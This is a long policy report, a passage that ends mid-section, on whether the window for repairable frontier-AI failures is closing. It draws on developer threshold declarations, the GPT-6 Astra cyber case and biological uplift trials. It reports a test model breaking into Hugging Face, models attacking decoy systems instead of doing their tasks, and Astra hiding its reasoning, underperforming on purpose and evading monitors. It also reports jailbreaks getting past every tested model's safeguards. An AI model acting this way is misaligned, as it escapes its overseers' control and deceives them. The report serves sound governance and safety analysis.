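# Is the low-stakes period for frontier AI ending? The evidence from company declarations, experiments, government tests and incidents

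## What the low-stakes window is and what would show that it is closing

The low-stakes window is the period in which people can still repair the damage from the worst plausible failure of a frontier AI system, or of a rule for it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. California and the European Union have begun to regulate these models, but nobody has long experience of which rules work. Some people therefore argue that governments should use the window as a rehearsal period, trying out rules while the damage from a bad rule or a misbehaving model can still be repaired. Governments can do this only if the window is still open, and the evidence on that is scattered across company declarations, experiments, government tests and incident reports.

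### The rehearsal argument

The argument for trying out AI rules early is that lawmakers rarely write a good rule for anything new at the first attempt. They put one in force, see what goes wrong and amend it, which works only if they can recover from the mistakes made in the meantime. A country that misses some faulty products because of a weak reporting rule can tighten the rule the next year. As AI models gain abilities, the possible mistakes get worse, and a country may not be able to recover from them.

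OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* contains an early version of this idea. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and argues that a gradual transition to AGI gives institutions time to put regulation in place and lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI planned to release weaker systems first, so that nobody would have just one chance to get a powerful system right. Its reason was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning without experience very difficult.

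Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same case at Stanford in 2024. In STVP's *Is developing AI worth the money* (2024), a transcript from the Stanford Technology Ventures Program, he says that AI and surprise "don't go well together" and that people want a gradual rollout they can influence. In STVP's *Responsible AI deployment* (2024), he describes frequent small releases as part of how everyone concerned comes to "negotiate what the rules of AI need to be". By October 2026, the company was applying the idea directly to law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to agree on safeguards today, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. Because OpenAI sells models, it has a commercial interest in arguing for early release and light first rules, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Both the essay and Altman's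 talk include the caveat that future developments could make continuous release a bad strategy, but neither specifies which developments would do so.

The idea predates AI. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, called it the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early on, when they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's remedy was "intelligent trial and error", which meant keeping designs flexible, limiting the harm from mistakes and learning fast. He also wanted innovation to proceed in steps small enough for people to learn from, and he advised against technologies that could not be developed this way. People who make the rehearsal argument usually leave that part out. They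 take the pace of AI as given and ask rule-makers to keep up.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries, describes a similar problem called the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave its people exposed. The danger of acting late here is that the harm happens before the rules are in place, whereas Collingridge worried that late rules would meet an entrenched industry. A government can try to escape both problems with a trial rule, which it can adopt on thin evidence and change later.

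One weak point is that governments may not change a trial rule later. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective measures, and a trial rule is in effect permanent if it has no review date or if a lobby has grown used to it.

For the low-stakes period to serve as a rehearsal, current systems must also resemble later ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, people can learn little from today's models and can at most practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so that experience with one helps to make the next one safe. Even so, it calls lessons from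 earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The rehearsal argument holds only if this picture of steady progress is roughly right. Regulators can probably learn from experience with current models how to get an honest incident report out of a company, or how long an inspection takes, and those lessons should carry over. They can learn much less about a kind of harm that has never happened.

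### The worst plausible failure, and how to measure it

"Low-stakes" describes the worst plausible outcome rather than the usual one. Most failures of AI models are small, such as a wrong answer or a broken piece of code, but the worst case can grow while the average stays small. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a model and one of them helps somebody kill ten thousand people. The average harm is one hundred-thousandth of a death per conversation, yet nobody would call those stakes low. The window closes when an unrepairable failure becomes possible, so it can close without anything visible happening. That may be long before such a failure occurs, if one ever does.

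The word "plausible" keeps the definition from covering every imaginable harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models, offers a workable test of plausibility, which is that somebody must be able to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the harm. The harm need not have happened before, and for new kinds of risk OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards anyway.

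The same document gives one measure of how bad the worst case has to be by defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high to focus on the gravest risks, and it deals with many lesser harms by other means. The threshold may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

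The legal threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

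Both bars use the size of a harm as a proxy for whether it can be repaired, which is what matters for the rehearsal argument. An economy can rebuild after losing $300 billion, but deaths can't be undone. Repair therefore has to mean that a society can absorb the loss and go on correcting its rules, as in aviation, where authorities learned much of what they know from crashes. If repair meant undoing every harm, no technology that kills would ever have had a low-stakes period. The severe-harm figure is a rough marker for where absorbing the loss stops being acceptable. Where to put it is a judgement, and a reader who would set it at 50 deaths will think the window is shorter.

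### Four conditions for an unrepairable failure

Developers try to anticipate danger with capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from being misused or from acting without permission, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI has two thresholds, called High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at Critical introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must be in place during development.

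For biological and chemical weapons, the High level depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. OpenAI asks whether the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat, with the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Developers have since acted on thresholds of this sort. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

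A model that crosses a threshold has a dangerous ability. An unrepairable failure takes more than that, and it helps to keep four conditions apart:

1. A model has the dangerous ability.
2. Someone can use that ability without effective safeguards in the way, or the model acts on it unprompted.
3. Nobody can undo the resulting harm.
4. Rule-makers cannot correct the rules before the next failure of the same kind.

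Until recently, the window stayed open because models lacked the ability to do severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that systems which could would come soon. Once a model has that ability, safety depends on its safeguards, and how good those are is open to dispute. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, reports that the time testers at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found some way past the protections of every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to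 get round will stop a casual troublemaker but probably not a determined group. What counts as an "effective" safeguard is also unsettled. The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company's safeguard standard for High models as "super vague", with no clear level of assurance that would be enough.

OpenAI's response to one of its own failures is an example of timely correction. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its more capable models. The new system checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires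 about 20% more computing. The people responsible were able to carry on after the error and change a rule, but the rule was internal to one company, and legislatures change rules more slowly.

If all four conditions hold in some domain, trial and error has stopped working there. Permanent harm on a large scale ends the low-stakes window even where rule-makers are quick, because quick correction can only prevent a repeat. Slow correction can also do damage by itself, even when each failure is repairable. If new failures keep arriving before anyone has fixed the rule that allowed the last one, a government has no chance to apply what it has learned.

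### Why there may be several windows

The conditions may be met for some harms before others, because harms differ in how far people can undo them. Much cyber damage is repairable. A company can restore files from backups, replace stolen passwords and patch the flaw that let the attacker in, and AI can help with all of this. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before strong attack abilities become widely available. Other cyber damage is permanent, such as the theft of a secret or a death caused by an attack that shuts down a hospital. At the extreme, OpenAI foresees models that could find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, which could lead to a "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems.

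An engineered epidemic is worse in this respect because the weapon copies itself. Quarantine and vaccines can limit the spread, but they come after people have died, and those deaths can't be reversed. OpenAI thinks that if the ability to create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones became common, millions of people could die, with few societal safeguards available. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, and OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because the potential severity is higher. However, an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge. Getting them may still be an obstacle, though Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how large an obstacle it is.

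Loss of control is harder to classify, partly because people define it differently. OpenAI means an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could last only an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which makes it close to irreversible by definition. A model that escapes a test environment and is shut down by engineers the same day would meet only OpenAI's definition. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control in their sense.

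A government could therefore try out reporting and monitoring rules on cyber incidents, where some failures are tolerable, while insisting on strong biological safeguards from the start. But the domains affect one another. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long stretches might get past the sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring that constrain it, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.

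Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, raise a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall them after release and that their safeguards are easier to remove. A release may do no immediate harm, but regulators cannot reverse it either, so the model's abilities remain available permanently. Faster AI research would affect all the domains at once. In OpenAI's framework, the Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI fears that new risks would then appear faster than its current oversight could identify and address them, and regulators would face the same problem with less information.

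### The kinds of evidence

Developers' declarations are evidence of what models can do, but a developer may treat a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule this out, as OpenAI says it has done. Experiments with novices measure uplift, which is how much a model helps them. Government tests measure what models can do under controlled conditions, and the UK government said explicitly that AISI's results did not assess real-world risk. Incident records show what models and attackers have done outside such tests. The time that open-weight models take to catch up indicates how long a developer's safeguards can matter. Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research indicate how much time rule-makers will have between one failure and the next.

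## The danger levels developers have assigned to their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have declared that some of their own models may have reached dangerous levels of ability. These declarations are evidence about the first condition for an unrepairable failure, which is that a model is able to cause one. The companies can run tests that outsiders can't, but they also wrote the rules they are applying, and how much a declaration proves depends on those rules.

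### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a plan, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on such plans.

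In early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of protections, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the protections of the next level. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger measures to stop people from getting help with weapons. It also added security against theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model without safeguards.

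The first threshold to matter concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the real work, and asked experts to probe the model. Anthropic explained in 2025 that it had to apply the stronger protections to any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, even if it was unsure whether the model had crossed it.

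The version now in force is 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds:

- AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI systems that can replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop new ones, with consequences as bad as COVID-19 or worse
- AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that they could plausibly commit sabotage and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe
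- AI systems that fully automate research or dramatically speed it up, which Anthropic for now assesses only for AI research

Anthropic's list of thresholds does not include hacking ability. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ a good deal. For new biological weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry protect models well enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to steal one or reliably get round its safeguards, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

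Anthropic's own experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body Anthropic set up. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

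Since 2025 Anthropic has changed the duties in this policy more than the thresholds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. That commitment applied whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced it with the company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay for as long as it needs to contain the risk if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and to match its competitors' protections if all of them have strong ones.

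Anthropic has barely changed its threshold for known weapons, though it removed the mention of radiological and nuclear ones. It revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026 and the AI research threshold in April and July.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The current version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each. Staff run automated benchmarks and bring in experts to probe the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process.

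OpenAI's 2025 rewrite changed the consequences of a high score. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI scored a model again after adding safeguards. It would not release a model that still scored High, or continue developing one that still scored Critical. OpenAI now scores the ability alone, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This may make little practical difference, because safeguards could also lower the score under the old rules. But the new rules clearly allow OpenAI to sell a model with Critical abilities if it judges its safeguards sufficient. The rules also let OpenAI relax its requirements, after saying so publicly, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So some of both companies' commitments now depend on what their rivals do.

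### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic activated the stronger protections of ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, but concluded that it "could not rule out the need". The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside experts who probed it found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

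Anthropic made this classification as a precaution, without knowing whether the model had passed the threshold. It didn't wait for proof because it wanted the protections to be ready before it needed them, and because it expected the first attempt to have faults that only use would reveal.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because making a weapon takes long and repeated help and a single leaked fact is of little use. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large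 files and staff would have a chance to notice.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as High in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The evidence on novices comes from uplift trials, which vary a good deal in quality.

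Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one as an early warning. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it said the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but none of the critical levels. That is a weaker declaration than a precautionary classification, because Google still thought it could tell that the model was below the critical level.

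In 2025 it was notable for OpenAI to treat even one product as High. In February 2026 the company deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was treating all three models in its new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. None of the three reached High in self-improvement.

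In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Then, in April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, which outside testers also examined. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company made this decision outside its own system of levels. A count of official threshold crossings would therefore omit one of the clearest signs of rising cyber ability in the first half of 2026.

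### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical in any category, and its case is the best documented. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Because a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, OpenAI tightened its internal controls at once. It isolated the test environments, strengthened the protection of the weights and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also set monitors to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

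A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, with no human intervention, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is code that uses a software flaw the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when its user supplies "only a high level desired goal".

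On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The headline result was 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. A perfect score on known flaws is weaker evidence than it looks, because people write about such flaws online and the solutions may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

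To get round this, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a website's code. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this newer set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Both models did far worse than on the original benchmark, either because contamination had inflated the older scores or because the newer flaws are harder. But Astra's lead over its predecessor grew, from about 1.3 times its score on the old set to 3.4 times on the new one. The exact ratio means little with 20 flaws from a single piece of software, but contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement.

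Results from another test, SRE-Bench, support the same conclusion. The test measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its makers wrote the programs from scratch and never published the source, so no model can have read it in training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

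The Critical definition concerns finding and exploiting new flaws in well-defended systems, which neither of these benchmarks measures. Other findings bear on this ability more directly. While working on the V8 set, Astra found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not planted or known about, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

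Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software that most people use, so these results are impressive, but they fall a little short of the written definition. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems and exploits of every severity. OpenAI said Astra can do this without a person "guiding each step", which is a looser condition than no human intervention. It published no result that directly tests the half of the definition about whole attacks. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra from outside, also found large gains, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI's experts may well have seen more than the company published. On the public evidence, "Critical" is a reasonable judgement based on a few strong results.

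OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI said its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting without permission. In a test of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI also placed decoy targets next to very hard tasks to test whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its work, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

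OpenAI placed further limits on access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions. The public version can do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but it blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and vetted defenders were to get them later. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported.

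OpenAI relies on monitors as a second line of defence, but they work less well on Astra, the model with the greatest ability to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for. Almost all the evasion came in tests where people had told it to evade, and OpenAI found Astra less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

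### The difference between "cannot rule out" and "has crossed"

A developer may say that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability because the model has become dangerous, or because the tests have become too easy to show that it has not. Once a model passes all the proxy tasks, testers can no longer tell whether it is just below the threshold or far above it. Anthropic made a related point about Opus 4, saying that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. We would therefore expect a run of precautionary classifications either if models were crossing thresholds or if testing were falling behind.

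After the 2025 classifications, two developers could no longer argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities in biology. OpenAI had still made that argument for its most advanced models in April 2025, but by July both companies were relying on safeguards instead. The classifications don't show that either model could have helped a novice make a weapon.

Astra's classification went from "cannot rule out" to "has crossed" in 25 days. The worry was correct in this case, which is evidence against the view that precautionary classifications are just a formality. We can't assume that the biological classifications would have gone the same way, because biological capabilities are harder to test than cyber ones. Testers can check whether an exploit works by running it against a copy of the target, without harming anyone, but they can't let a novice build a dangerous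 pathogen to see whether the model's help was good enough. A developer may therefore have to leave a model in the biological "cannot rule out" category for years. Anthropic's decision to keep its ASL-3 protections shows that it still thinks they are prudent, but is little evidence of what Opus 4 could do.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic made a different kind of declaration, telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report that judged Claude Mythos 5.2 not to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible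 because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has seen. This means a company can declare a threshold met before any of its models has passed it.

Developers use "threshold" for at least three claims of different strength: that they cannot show a model is safe, as with Opus 4; that they tested the model and found the dangerous ability, as with Astra; or that they expect the ability soon. Only the Astra declaration is direct evidence that the first condition for an unrepairable failure holds, and it covers only cybersecurity, where much of the damage is repairable.

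### Companies as judges of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own thresholds, test their own models against them and make the final decision on the result. Neither company denies this, and both point to outside checks. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a large amount of unpublished data.

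In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had placed them below the AI research threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Still, METR, an outside reviewer, was more worried than the company. If developers exaggerated their models' capabilities, one would expect a reviewer with access to the data to lower the estimate.

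Anthropic had the right to remove unpublished information from what METR wrote. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, so the public gets an independent opinion but cannot check how METR reached it.

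The charge that companies loosen their commitments as they approach a threshold is better supported. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one before. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, arguing that abilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that this made little difference to the risk, because few employees would be able to steal a model and would-be weapon makers were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after the company said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold.

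The person who led that rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. They conceded that the company was responsible for the common impression that it had committed to pause alone if necessary. GovAI also narrowly supported the rewrite, because it thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, though whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

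I would separate the thresholds from the duties here.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision made the AI research threshold harder to meet by excluding cases in which AI tools had greatly sped up its research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, which does not fit the idea that it moves thresholds to avoid reaching them. However, reaching a threshold now obliges Anthropic to do less than its 2025 policy did, and a declaration that requires less of a company is weaker evidence that the company believes it. Voluntary commitments therefore give governments a poor guarantee that effective safeguards will be in place when a model becomes dangerous.

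A company might also gain from calling its own model dangerous, since a model too dangerous to release freely is presumably a very good one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One rise in a share price isn't evidence of motive, but it does show that caution need not hurt a company with investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a good reputation for safety attracts staff and customers and so pushes other companies to match it. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its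 mission.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, used significant computing power for monitoring and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers doing legitimate work. Outsiders can also check some of the evidence, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the danger claims are advertising. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm whether the two zero-days were real, and government testers can measure a model's hacking ability themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic can check a forecast about its future models in this way.

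## Experiments on whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the biological safeguards on their 2025 models without knowing whether those models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers can't let volunteers try to make one, so they measure how much AI helps with substitute tasks: exam questions, written plans, and laboratory work with harmless materials. The results depend heavily on the task. In one 2025 experiment, access to a model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable protocol by almost five, but in a laboratory experiment that summer, it made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

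### What each kind of test can show

In a question test, researchers ask a model biology questions and compare its score with that of human experts. They can easily repeat the test for every new model, so it is useful for tracking progress. But it doesn't involve users, and someone who asks the wrong questions or can't tell right answers from wrong ones may get little help from a model that scores well. Anthropic's red team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, argues that testers also need to involve real people and compare the model with the internet, the easiest alternative.

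In a planning trial, researchers give one group a model and the internet, give a control group only the internet, and grade the plans everyone writes or their answers to hard problems. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much the model helps. A good plan can still fail if the person following it has never used a pipette, and graders may miss errors that laboratory work would expose.

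In a laboratory trial, the two groups do the physical work, using harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. This comes closest to the real task, though the organisers supply the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Laboratory trials are also slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and the models they test are old by the time the results appear.

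Researchers express uplift in several ways, and the figures aren't interchangeable. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet and 30% succeed with a model. The success rate has tripled, so the uplift ratio is 3. The odds of success have risen from 10:90 to 30:70, so the odds ratio is about 3.9. People often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates, which makes the uplift sound larger than it is. Neither number shows how likely success is, since a ratio of 3 could also describe a rise from one in a million to three in a million.

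### Question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in virology, often with an image. Its strictest version gives credit for a question only if the test-taker picks every true statement and no false one. Experts averaged 22.1% on that version. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

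In its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic used the expert average as a warning line. Opus 4 scored above it, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under its ordinary protections. By Anthropic's own judgement, then, a model could beat the expert average on this test and still be well short of the weapons threshold. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, or too easy to be informative. Other biology tests have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below expert level on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them.

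Open-ended questions leave less room for guessing, and the AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 of them in each of chemistry and biology for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models passed the experts' biology score in early 2024, and the best later exceeded it by up to 60% in relative terms, which is a score of about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. Troubleshooting from photographs is probably the help a novice in the lab would want most, and models did not overtake experts on those questions until mid-2025.

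AISI also had models write laboratory protocols. From late 2024 some of these were good enough to work, which AISI staff confirmed by testing a selection in a laboratory. The same models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Other language models graded the answers to the troubleshooting questions, and AISI says checking the reliability of such graders remains a large part of its work on methods.

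Models did less well on OpenAI's test of a similar skill, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The test asked them to fix a serious error in each of 108 published protocols. ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, reached 43.8%, still under the experts' consensus score of 54%. Whether models had reached expert level at troubleshooting in 2025 therefore depended on whose test was used.

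### Planning trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points). People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11), or 1.70 times the control group's score, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13), or 2.53 times. Every participant made at least one critical error.

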